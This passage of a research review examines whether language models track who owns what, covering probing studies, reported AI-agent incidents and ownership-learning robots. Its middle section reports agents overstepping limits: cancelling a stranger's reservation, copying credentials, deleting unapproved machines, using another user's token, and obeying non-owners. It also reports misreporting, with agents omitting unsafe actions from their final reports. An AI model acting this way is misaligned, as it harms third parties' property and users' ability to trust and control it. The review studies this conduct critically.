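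Noles and Keil note that the first possessor in such stories is often also the first owner, so a bias towards the first possessor can look like a bias towards the first owner. Another version could begin with Ben using the tervick and then reveal that he had borrowed it from Ana. The comparison should also include a version of Friedman and colleagues' test, to show whether a model relies on the order of events or on the object's history.

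To find out why the models gave so little of the cottage to A, researchers would remove one feature at a time: the neighbours' opinion, the repairs, the payments, B's honest mistake and finally the many years. They would also need versions that combine some of these features, because the neighbours' opinion might matter only after a long stay. Some people should judge the same versions by choosing one owner, which would allow a comparison with the child experiments, and others by dividing points, which would show how close the claims seemed. Both groups should also be able to answer that nobody owns the cottage.

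Tan and colleagues ran each model at least ten times on every item and changed the order of the answers between runs. An ownership study should do the same, and also swap the characters' names, to guard against accidental preferences. But the runs all come from one model, so a model that names the first possessor in three runs out of ten does not correspond to three children in ten who hold the bias.

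Finally, the researchers would have to check whether the models had memorised the published experiments. They could compare the models' answers to the original stories with their answers to new stories of the same difficulty, and include small changes that reverse the right answer. In the theft story, for example, Billy could tell John before going for his drink that John can keep the bus. A model that takes this change into account should answer that the bus is John's, while one repeating the published result will probably still answer that it is Billy's.

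Current models would probably get most of the plain gifts and thefts right, so the discarded object and the gift that the giver wants back are likely to be more informative. Comparing how models and children develop requires testing more than finished models. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) recommends examining models at successive stages of training, because they rely on simple word patterns early on and form more complex representations later. Giving the tervick stories to versions of one model saved during training would show whether it goes through a stage of naming the first possessor before it learns that a gift changes the owner.

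## Whether models keep an internal record of who owns what

Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether a model keeps a record of the owner or works out the owner from the wording when asked. A model could get every version of the tervick story right either way.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers mainly study these in two ways. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about a story from the activations. If the probe works on new stories, the activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it. To test that, researchers change the activations, often by copying some from another story, and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

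### Toy stories about who has the milk

The best-known early tests of story understanding often involve characters giving objects to each other. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 simple tasks generated by a program that simulates people moving around and handling objects. In one task, Mary gives a cake to Fred, who gives it to Bill, and the system has to identify who gave it to Fred. In another, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, and takes some milk and an apple, and the system has to count the objects he is holding. In a third, it has to list what he is holding.

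A standard neural network of the time scored 70% on giving, 49% on counting and 45% on listing. A more elaborate network, whose training data also marked the relevant sentences, scored 98%, 85% and 91%.

These tasks test possession. The simulation tracks where each object is and who is carrying it, but not who owns it. When Mary gives Fred the cake, the program moves it from her to him, so a loan would look the same as a gift. Theft is impossible because a character cannot take an object that somebody else has. After Daniel drops the football, no question depends on whether it is still his. *Using NLU in Context for Question Answering*, by Ball (2017), reports perfect scores on counting and listing for a hand-built system that did no statistical learning.

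*Xapagy* (2011), a system for reasoning about stories, has separate relations for holding and owning. Little Red Riding Hood "holds" a basket, while Mary "legally-owns" a little lamb. The system's designer supplied both relations, whereas a language model would have to learn them from text.

### Following objects through a story

Entity tracking means keeping up with where things are and how they change. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) trained probes on two early models, BART and T5, to predict the final contents of beakers from the activations at the words that first described each beaker. The probes had some success, but *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that later work found most of it came from trivial cases. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022)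 also found that the models' predictions did not match what the probes had read, which suggests that the models either had not captured the state of the world or were not using it.

Models have since become very good at the task. Drożdż and Heilbron gave 48 people and several models short stories and asked where objects ended up. People were right about 75% of the time when they had to write the answer, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 were nearly perfect.

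Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models do this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what is in the boxes, describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. At that last word, probes on CodeLlama-13B could detect whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. The model apparently had information about the contents of Box 1 without keeping an inventory of all the boxes. Simple probes can miss information stored in a complicated form, so this doesn't rule out an inventory.

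Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles removal by putting a kind of "removed" tag on the object, regardless of which box it came from. When they erased the tag at the word for the object, the object reappeared in the model's answers. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect. A tag like this should cause particular mistakes, so they wrote new texts to test for them. The table shows how often two models wrongly treated the object as gone.

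| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the one in Box 0 is removed | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is removed from Box 1 and then put in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

This is extrapolation from experiments with boxes, but if models handle ownership in a similar way, they might make mistakes when Ana and Cara own identical balls and only Ana gives hers away, or when Ben gives a present back to Ana. The larger model's near-perfect result on the peach suggests that current models would rarely make the second mistake. Handling ownership this way would also mean that models have nothing like the stored attribute that Blake and Harris proposed for children, and only work out who the owner is when a question requires it. That would matter for an agent told to free up space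 on a drive, because nothing in the instruction requires it to work out whose files are there.

### Connecting a thing to the right person

To answer "Who owns the bicycle?", a model also has to connect the bicycle with Ana rather than someone else in the story. Researchers call this binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied binding in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using texts that pair people with things.

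In their main example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second text into the model's run on the first. If those activations point to the second pair in the list, the model should now answer "jam". If they point to whatever goes with Ann, it should answer "ale". If they point directly to pie, it should answer "pie".

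The models used all three mechanisms. With 20 groups in the list, Gemma 2 2B relied on position for groups at the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, position explained only about 20% of its answers, and the other two mechanisms explained more. A formula combining all three had 95% agreement with the models' predictions.

A model could presumably use the same mechanisms for "Ana owns the bicycle and Ben owns the kite". A loan is harder because it connects both Ana and Ben with the bicycle, and the model has to distinguish owning it from having it.

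Whether a network learns to do so may depend on its training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to complete patterns such as ABA and ABB. In some versions of the training data, any token could play the part of A or B, while in others each token always played the same part. Both kinds of network did almost perfectly on ordinary test items. But when Li and Webb altered the activations that should encode the part a token plays, the answer switched 98% of the time in the networks trained on varied data and almost never in the others. Networks trained on fixed parts with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens also failed when the parts were reversed, but those with a larger vocabulary did not.

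People in stories mostly hold their own things, so a network could often use a single record for both holder and owner. But ordinary text also contains plenty of loans and thefts, and nobody knows whether these are enough to make a model record the two separately.

### Two versions of the same milk jug

Research on beliefs shows that a model can keep two facts about one object separate. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories like one about Noor, a barista who fills a jug with oat milk. A coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. If she doesn't, she believes the jug contains oat milk, while the reader knows it contains almond milk.

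Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes for what was true and for what the character believed. In Mistral-7B, the probes could detect what was true from many of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They could not detect Noor's belief from most heads, but they could from a group in the middle layers, with over 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found heads of this kind in LLaVA-Next-Video, which processes images as well as text.

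Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction corresponding to "the character believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on stories where the character was mistaken rose from 33% to 66%, while random pushes made no difference. Its accuracy on the other stories fell from 95% to 85%, but the share of stories with both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on mistaken characters also rose, from 47% to 74%, but its share of stories with both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. The push may mostly have made DeepSeek-7B favour a different answer.

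*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how Llama 3 70B answers such questions. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its type, and stores the marks for the character and container together with the drink. To answer the question, it uses these marks to find the right drink.

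The best evidence for an internal record comes from an experiment in which Prakash and colleagues used two stories. In one story the right answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned, and in the other it was tea, the first. When they copied the model's middle-layer activations from the tea story into the coffee story, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story and an answer that neither story would normally produce. So these layers contained a pointer to the first drink, and not yet the word "tea". Copying from the last layers produced "tea". They found supporting evidence in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 14B, but they analysed only stories that the models got right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models' performance on belief tests is still brittle when the format changes.

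### Why lending, theft and gifts are the telling cases

None of these experiments concerns ownership, and nobody appears to have published a study of whether language models keep an internal record of owners. Xiao and colleagues measured only answers, and a model could give the cottage's first owner 45 points with or without such a record, so the question remains open. The work on beliefs makes separate records of holder and owner plausible, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

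Lending, theft and gifts are the natural place to look, because Ben ends up with the tervick each time.

| Event | Who has it afterwards | Who owns it afterwards | May Ben use it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana lends it to Ben | Ben | Ana | Yes, for now |
| Ben steals it from Ana | Ben | Ana | No |
| Ana gives it to Ben | Ben | Ben | Yes |

If the three events were equally common, a probe could reach 67% accuracy by always predicting that Ana is the owner. The experiment therefore needs other stories. For example, Ana could sell the tervick to Cara while Ben still has it on loan, which changes the owner but not the holder. With three characters, there are nine combinations of holder and owner. If all nine are equally common, knowing who has the tervick doesn't help in guessing who owns it.

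### Looking for two records

The experiment should use a model that already correctly answers questions about both the holder and the owner. The experimenter should ask who has the tervick with them, who owns it and who is entitled to sell it. "Whose tervick is it?" would be a poor question, because the English possessive also covers things that people borrow or use. *Adposition and Case Supersenses v2.6* (2017), a guide to labelling such words, gives the example of "Mary's delivery truck", which belongs to the company she works for.

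Researchers would then train one probe for the holder and another for the owner. They should test the owner probe on new wordings, such as "Ana told him to bring it back on Friday", since otherwise it might only be detecting the word "lent". They should also check how well a probe does with fixed word vectors, which are the same whatever happens in the story. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) provides such a baseline. If the probe on fixed vectors did equally well, the owner probe would be picking up associations between words, such as dolls with girls. Researchers should run the probes before and after the question, because Tang and colleagues' results suggest that probes may only be able to detect the owner once the model has to use that information.

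If both probes work, the next step is to change one record at a time. Suppose Ana has lent the tervick to Ben. The researchers alter only the activations that seem to encode the owner, so that they match a story in which Cara owns it. The model should then answer that Cara is entitled to sell the tervick and that Ben still has it. If they instead alter only the activations for the holder, the model should answer that Cara has the tervick and Ana still owns it. They should make these changes at a later sentence that is identical in every story, such as "The tervick was heavy", so that they aren't just replacing the word "lent" with "sold".

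If changing the owner always changed the holder too, and vice versa, that would count against separate records. If the owner probe worked but changing those activations had no effect on any answer, the information would be present but the model would probably not be using it there. Failing to find an owner record would be weaker evidence, because the researchers might have looked in the wrong place. That evidence would be much stronger if the same methods repeatedly found and changed the holder in stories where the model also named the owner correctly. The model would then probably be working out the owner from the events each time.

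The change might also affect only some of the answers. If the model named Cara as the owner but still said that Ben should return the tervick to Ana, the researchers would have found a record of who is called the "owner" that was not connected to an owner's rights.

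## What AI agents do with resources that belong to others

An agent that deletes Ana's spreadsheet while freeing up space on a shared drive may not have detected that the file had an owner. It may have detected this but treated its ability to delete the file as permission to do so. It may have inferred that the file was Ben's and that Ben had agreed. Or it may have identified Ana as the owner and deleted the file anyway because that was the quickest way to finish. Telling the agent whose file it is would prevent only some of these failures.

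Saying that an agent "knew" who owned a resource can only mean that its text or internal activity identified the owner. Published accounts of incidents often leave out this evidence. They also can't show how often agents misuse other people's resources, because nobody reports the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### A stranger on a waitlist

In August 2026, Australian media reported that an agent had booked gym classes for Andrew Bird, a software developer, further ahead than the gym allowed. The agent ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models through OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to tools such as a browser and email. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked about moving up. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the agent cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list, which moved Bird to third. He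 asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not.

Accounts differ slightly on what Bird asked. TechSpot reports that he asked whether the agent could move him to the top, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to move him up. Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), stresses in a notice that he did not explicitly approve the removal. But his approval would not have been enough, because the place was not his to give away. As in Boyer's example of the queue, people treat such a place as belonging to the person waiting.

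The agent told Bird that the booking system did not check who was cancelling "other people's reservations", and according to Cyber Daily it later mentioned "the person I removed". Both messages show that it had correctly identified the place as someone else's, but they came after the cancellation, and the published accounts don't include what the model wrote beforehand. It may have taken the missing check for permission, or it may have recognised that the place was off limits and cancelled the reservation anyway.

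The security firm Aikido then built an imitation booking system with the same weaknesses and ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it through OpenClaw ten times. The agent exceeded the booking limit in nine runs and cancelled another (invented) customer's reservation in two. The removal was therefore repeatable, but with only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Aikido tested one version of OpenClaw on one application, with Claude's extended reasoning switched off, and warned against generalising from the results. It expected more reasoning to lead to more refusals.

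### Not noticing that there is an owner

Incidents are poor evidence that an agent overlooked an owner, because overlooking something leaves no trace. An experiment can test for it by adding a reminder and changing nothing else. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro in simulated homes and streets. Each model received an image of the scene and an ordinary goal, such as finding something to drink at a friend's house, and planned a series of actions. It could always reach the goal with or without breaking a social norm.

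In some trials, the instructions did not mention the norm. In others, they included a broad reminder, such as to respect privacy, or stated the specific rule. Four of the eleven kinds of task concern property or something close to it. The table shows how often the models followed the norm, and each figure is based on 150 trials.

| Task | No reminder | Broad reminder | Specific rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
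| Not touching a friend's belongings without permission | 56% | 93% | 100% |
| Staying out of someone's bedroom | 1% | 17% | 71% |
| Putting a mop back after using it | 0% | 11% | 50% |
| Waiting in a queue | 9% | 35% | 32% |

The models always left the friend's belongings alone once they were given the rule, so their earlier failures were not caused by an inability to comply. The bedroom figures are harder to interpret because the friend asks for help finding a ball, which is in a bedroom with an open door, and a guest could reasonably take the request as permission to look there. In the queue task, most plans failed even when the instructions said not to cut in, so something other than overlooking the norm must have caused those failures. The models may have had trouble finding the end of the line.

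Further trials with Gemini 3 Pro, covering all eleven kinds of task, suggest that it had trouble connecting what it saw with rules it already had. Without help, it followed the norm in 22% of trials. A written description of the relevant facts, such as that the drink appeared to be somebody's personal property, raised this rate to 67%, almost as high as when the rule was stated (70%). Giving the model five general norms from a large database raised the rate only to 25%. However, some of the descriptions went beyond the facts, such as the one for the bedroom, which added that the agent needed to consider whether it should go in.

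*NormGym* (2026) found a similar difference when agents had to work out unfamiliar norms. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in the summer of 2026, completed its task and followed the norm in 44% of cases, compared with 91% when it was told the norm. The tests covered social norms in general, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show that it holds for ownership.

For an agent on a shared drive, a file with Ana's name in its history is like the drink in the friend's house. The agent may have access to the name throughout the task without it affecting the plan, as the experiments with boxes also suggested.

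### Taking access for permission

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a case in which a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job could not read its files in cloud storage, the model found login credentials on one machine, copied them to another and restarted the job. The user had not authorised it to look for credentials or move them.

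These credentials may have been the user's own, in which case the model took nothing from a third party. But permission to do a job covers only some uses of the things within reach. A person who lends a plumber a house key has not agreed to have it copied, and the user here had not agreed to have the credentials copied.

OpenAI attributes much of this behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to the assumption that an action is allowed unless it is clearly prohibited. That assumption saves time when an agent is editing its user's own draft, but it is wrong for other people's property, because an owner's right to exclude others covers even uses the owner hasn't explicitly forbidden. Preschoolers seem to understand this, since they listed few uses for other people's objects.

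In July 2026, developers complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without authorisation, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* notes that one of them, Shumer, had given the agent full access to his computer. Full access let the agent delete his files, but it did not mean he wanted them deleted. These reports establish that people lost data, but not why the agent deleted it. It may have mistaken the files for temporary ones.

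Sometimes the limits are unclear. In a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol was allowed to attack only a simulated network, but it also used an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. OpenAI reports that the institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, and that this may have contributed. The omission makes the model's conduct easier to understand, but the token was not the model's to use just because it was publicly accessible.

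### Misjudging whose it is

In the other property case in OpenAI's report, a user approved the deletion of three virtual machines, which the user identified by name. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a larger one. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking. It stopped programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

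The simplest explanation is that the model mistook these machines for the ones the user meant. A person asked to throw out a friend's three old chairs from a shared cellar might make the same kind of mistake. But the model may have treated approval to delete three machines as approval to delete any three. It may also have missed or ignored the running programs, which were a sign that somebody was using the machines. OpenAI published only a short summary written by its monitoring system, which leaves out who owned the substitute machines, so the case may not involve a third party's property.

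An agent can also be wrong about who has the right to give permission. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts and file storage, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, the person who configured it and controlled what it could do. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with published weights.

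The agents mostly did what people other than the owner asked, as long as the request did not look harmful. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a social security number from an email but forwarded the whole email, with the number and bank details still in it. This agent apparently treated the number as confidential only when a request mentioned it.

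However, the agents did not treat everyone as an owner. One refused a stranger's request to meet its owner, although it revealed the owner's private email address in the process. The agents also refused to hand over their configuration files. They seem to have judged requests mainly by whether the requests looked suspicious, and only sometimes by whether the person was entitled to make them.

In another case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent couldn't delete single emails, so it offered to reset its whole email setup, and did so after she agreed. The reset cut off the agent's access to the mailbox, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the software. The email was still on the mail provider's server. As with Bird and the waitlist, the person who approved the action had no right to. The agent might have confused her authority with the owner's, or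 put protecting her secret ahead of protecting his property.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible and did not try to estimate how often they occur. They report that the agents obeyed most such requests, but the researchers were looking for weaknesses, so this does not show how often agents would obey in ordinary use.

### Knowing the owner and carrying on

The clearest case of an agent knowingly using someone else's property comes from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Aikido later used. When the model could not get past an obstacle in its task, it found a misplaced access token for GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and used it although it knew the token belonged to another user. According to TechRepublic, Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for the model warned that it could be "overly agentic", taking risky actions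 without asking first.

If that account is right, the model did not need to be told that the token had an owner or that the owner was someone else. It might still have believed that the owner wouldn't mind, or that an employee's token was available for any company work. Ruling out these possibilities would require knowing whether the model also recognised that it lacked permission.

Anthropic reports evidence of something closer to that for a later model, Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity indicates that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This is stronger evidence than a message written afterwards, which could be a reconstruction. However, a transgressive action need not involve anyone else's property. The model might, for example, edit its user's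 own file after being told not to. The finding makes it more plausible that agents knowingly override owners, but it does not show that the model records who the owner is.

Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that an agent that knows a rule can still fail to reconcile it with its task. They used another model to label the reason for each failure. As the reminders became more specific, failures to recognise the norm fell from 47% of all trials to 13%, while failures to satisfy both the norm and the goal rose from 7% to 22%. This second group includes agents that followed the norm but gave up on the goal, so only some of the agents in it put the task first.

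Pressure to finish a task probably contributes to overstepping. GPT-5.6 Sol oversteps more than its predecessor, and OpenAI suspects this is partly because it is more persistent. OpenAI has also seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasise persistence. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it can also lead an agent that lacks a password to use somebody else's.

### How often agents overstep

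The largest measurement, from *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), covers more than ownership. The researchers gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching one from a website, and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing page or a refusal of access. No one was trying to trick the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent did something that the researchers' grading model classed as unsafe at medium or high severity. Among 406 successful runs without an error, the grading model found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

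The 65% includes false claims in reports and unsolicited emails to strangers, as well as attempts to get at protected files, so it doesn't measure how often agents misuse other people's property. It also depends on the mix of errors, and more than half of the runs with GPT-5, the model tested most, involved a missing web page.

In the most relevant runs, a user asked GPT-5 to summarise a file that it did not have permission to read, although the computer would have let it override the restriction. Jha and colleagues counted 21 cases of access to protected resources and 30 of disclosing private content in 72 such runs. However, the user may have owned the file. The restriction was a reason to check with the user, but it did not prove that the file belonged to someone else.

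Agents' final reports left out about half of the unsafe behaviours. Bird learned about the person on the waitlist because his agent told him, so many similar incidents may go unnoticed. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer did not make unsafe behaviour less frequent. This counts against Aikido's expectation that more reasoning would help, although Aikido was discussing a different model and task.

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 continue real coding sessions at the company from the same points, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor rated the severity of each continuation. Sol reached level 3 of 4 more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI says that the absolute rate was low. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It includes deleting cloud data without approval, but also disabling a monitoring system, which need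 not affect anyone's property.

In a separate test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's changes while doing a task, Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. The smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had relied on extra cautionary instructions to protect users' data with earlier models, but trained GPT-5.6 to protect it without them. The difference in scores may therefore reflect the instructions as well as the models.

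Anthropic reports the opposite trend. On a test of destructive actions, the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 takes fewer risks on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6. The two companies use different tests, so their results can't show whose agents are safer with other people's property. They do suggest that more capable agents need not be more destructive, although Jha and colleagues found that five of their thirteen types of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common in larger and newer OpenAI models.

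### Judgement and conduct

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the 24 configurations Xiao and colleagues tested on COAT. Its answers were about as close to people's as the average model's (an energy distance of 0.305, against 0.336). So a model with fairly ordinary judgements about disputed cottages and pianos also deleted work on machines its user had not named. This suggests a gap between what the model would say about ownership and what it does, much like that in children who defend other people's toys and still grab them.

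Sol probably would have said the substitute machines were off limits if someone had asked, but its similarity to people on COAT does not establish this. COAT covers only disputed things, and nothing in OpenAI's summary suggests that the machines were in dispute. COAT's questions also name the claimants and are directly about ownership, while an agent cleaning up machines has to consider ownership without being prompted.

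The incidents are also a selected sample. The low rates suggest that Sol may respect other people's things in nearly all of its sessions. If so, its conduct may usually match its judgements and depart from them only under unusual pressure.

An agent acts against its own judgement only if it knows it should leave something alone and uses it anyway. An agent that overlooks the owner hasn't judged the matter at all, while one that mistakes access for permission or picks the wrong machines has judged badly. The Opus 4.6 token case is the best candidate for a real gap between judgement and action. However, Xiao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, not Opus 4.6, and newer models' answers don't show how an older model would have answered.

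A direct test would compare a model's judgements about ownership with its conduct in the same cases. Researchers could put Ana's spreadsheet on a shared drive and ask a model, in a new conversation, whose it is and whether an agent with orders to free up space may delete it. They would then give the same model access to the drive and the same orders. In some runs they would stop it just before a deletion and repeat the questions. In others they would let it continue without asking, because being asked might make it more careful.

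If the model answered correctly in the new conversation but wrongly during the task, the task would have distorted its judgement. If it answered correctly both times and still deleted the spreadsheet when the run resumed, it would be acting against its judgement. If it deleted the spreadsheet only in the runs without a question, it probably had not considered the owner until asked. The test would also need a version in which the spreadsheet belonged to the user giving the orders, who wanted it deleted. Otherwise, an agent that never deleted anything would appear to respect Ana's ownership.

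## Robots and household systems built to learn ownership

An agent on a shared drive can delete a spreadsheet without working out whose it is, but several robotics groups have given their robots an explicit record of who owns what. The record is usually there so that a robot told "bring me my cup" knows which cup belongs to the speaker. It can also stop a robot from throwing the cup away.

### Learning from "Don't, that's Casey's!"

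*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes an early system, built before language models were much use for this task. For each object, the system stores a probability of ownership for each known person. These probabilities can add up to more than one because two people may own an object together. The system also stores rules, such as a ban on throwing away anything somebody owns, and permissions for single objects, which allow for exceptions such as a favourite pencil that nobody else may touch.

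If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and Alexis is the only person it knows, the rule against throwing away owned things applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that strength is above a threshold set by the user. It may do anything that no rule forbids, so a robot that starts with no rules will throw things away until somebody objects. OpenAI partly blames the same default for GPT-5.6 Sol's overstepping.

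Suppose a robot reaches for a mug to take it to the sink, and someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot updates its probabilities for who owns the mug and records in its permissions that it should not pick the mug up. It also counts the remark as support for a general rule about Casey's things, because the reason given was Casey's ownership. "Don't touch my stuff" may mean "while I'm using it", but hardly ever means "don't touch anybody's stuff". So the system does not widen a rule beyond what the speaker said, and narrows it if it conflicts with what people have already allowed. It can learn a wider rule from examples, such as when people have stopped it from picking up several owned blocks and let it pick up an unowned one.

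Often people say only "don't throw that away", without naming an owner. The system can still learn something about ownership from this, using Bayes' rule:

*P*(Casey's | forbidden) = *P*(forbidden | Casey's) × *P*(Casey's) / *P*(forbidden)

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the mug is Casey's. If it is hers, throwing it away is certainly forbidden. If it is not, there is still a 0.1 chance that throwing it away is forbidden, perhaps because it belongs to someone else. The overall chance that it is forbidden is 1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37. Being told "forbidden" therefore raises the chance that the mug is Casey's to 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81. If other reasons for keeping mugs were common enough to raise the 0.1 to 0.5, the chance would rise only to 0.46. If the household kept every mug regardless of its owner, the chance would stay at 0.3.

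Children assume that whoever refuses permission is the owner, but the formula does not include who spoke. An objection from Ben raises the probability that the mug is Casey's as much as an objection from Casey would.

### Blocks and a video

Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people who each owned five of them. The robot had to learn that it must not throw away owned blocks, pick up one person's blocks, or collect red ones. When it knew every owner and had been told what was allowed for every block, the rules it learned were 99.5% accurate. When it was unsure who owned the blocks and had been told what was allowed for only a quarter of them, accuracy was 76%, while assuming that everything is allowed was 58% accurate.

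The robot identified owners with about 90% accuracy with or without the Bayesian step, because the people who gave permissions in this test also named the owners. Tan and colleagues report that the step works when people give permissions without naming owners, but they publish no figures for that case.

In a further test, the robot had to clear all 20 blocks and learned only from being corrected. It averaged 6.3 mistakes both when throwing blocks away and when collecting them, while a robot that learned nothing averaged 15 and 8.75 respectively. On the collecting task, its learned rules were 97.5% accurate but its judgements about owners were 34% accurate, because only one person's ownership mattered and it heard about nobody else's. A robot can evidently behave well around property without knowing who owns most of it, as long as its rules cover the situation.

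The evidence from a real robot is a video of Baxter, a two-armed machine, in three scenarios, and includes no success rates. In one, Baxter refuses a second user's order to throw away an object it has classified as the first user's. The second user then claims to be the sole owner and repeats the order, and Baxter, which has no way to treat a claim as possibly false, throws the object away.

Learning from correction requires a teacher. The simulated agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) instead learned norms by assuming that most others already follow a shared set. They settled on common rules even when they started with different beliefs about what the rules were.

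### Asking when the owner is uncertain

*Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, May 2026) describes COIN, a system that uses a language model for much of its ownership inference. For each object in a simulated home, GPT-4o receives the residents' roles (Bob is a father and office worker, Mary a mother and homemaker, Tom their school-age son) and a summary of who has used the object, how often and how recently. It also receives information about nearby and similar-looking objects, including their owners if known. GPT-4o then gives each resident an ownership score between 0 and 1. The scores need not add up to 1, so several people can score highly for a shared object.

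COIN uses conformal prediction to turn a language model's scores into a set of plausible owners with a known error rate, because a score of 0.7 does not mean that the model is right 70% of the time. For each object whose owners are known, it records the highest score that the model gave to a true owner. It then picks a cutoff that about 80% of these scores reach. For a new object, the set includes everyone who scores at or above the cutoff. If the cutoff were 0.6, for example, and Mary scored 0.7, Tom 0.65 and Bob 0.1 for a cup, the set would be Mary and Tom. If new objects resemble the ones used to choose the cutoff, the set will include a true owner at least 80% of the time. Hashimoto and colleagues say that this guarantee covers all the owners of a shared object, but it covers only one of them because the cutoff is based on each object's highest-scoring owner.

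A large set of plausible owners means that the robot should ask somebody, but COIN follows a stricter rule. It averages the scores within each set, asks about the object with the lowest average, and updates its estimates. It repeats this until its estimate for every object is about as certain as those for the most certain 5% of the known objects. COIN can therefore ask about an object even when the set contains only one plausible owner.

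The simulated home had 34 objects and a week of recorded use. The main comparison was with ActOwL, an earlier question-asking system from the same group. Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues describe ActOwL in *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects*. The table gives subset accuracy, the share of objects for which a method named exactly the right owner or owners, averaged over ten trials where results varied.

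| Method | Subset accuracy | Questions asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COIN | 0.988 | 28.4 |
| COIN without residents' roles | 0.985 | 33.3 |
| COIN without usage history | 0.988 | 32.5 |
| COIN without questions | 0.574 | 0 |
| ActOwL | 0.674 | 19.7 |
| Name the most frequent user | 0.647 | 0 |
| Name the most recent user | 0.588 | 0 |
| Language model with only the object's location and appearance | 0.182 | 0 |

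COIN's final accuracy of 0.988 came mostly from asking questions. It asked 28.4 questions about 34 objects, so if each question concerned a different object, it inferred the owners of only five or six without asking. Without questions, it was slightly less accurate than assigning each object to whoever used it most. The roles and the usage history each reduced the number of questions by four or five but hardly affected the final accuracy.

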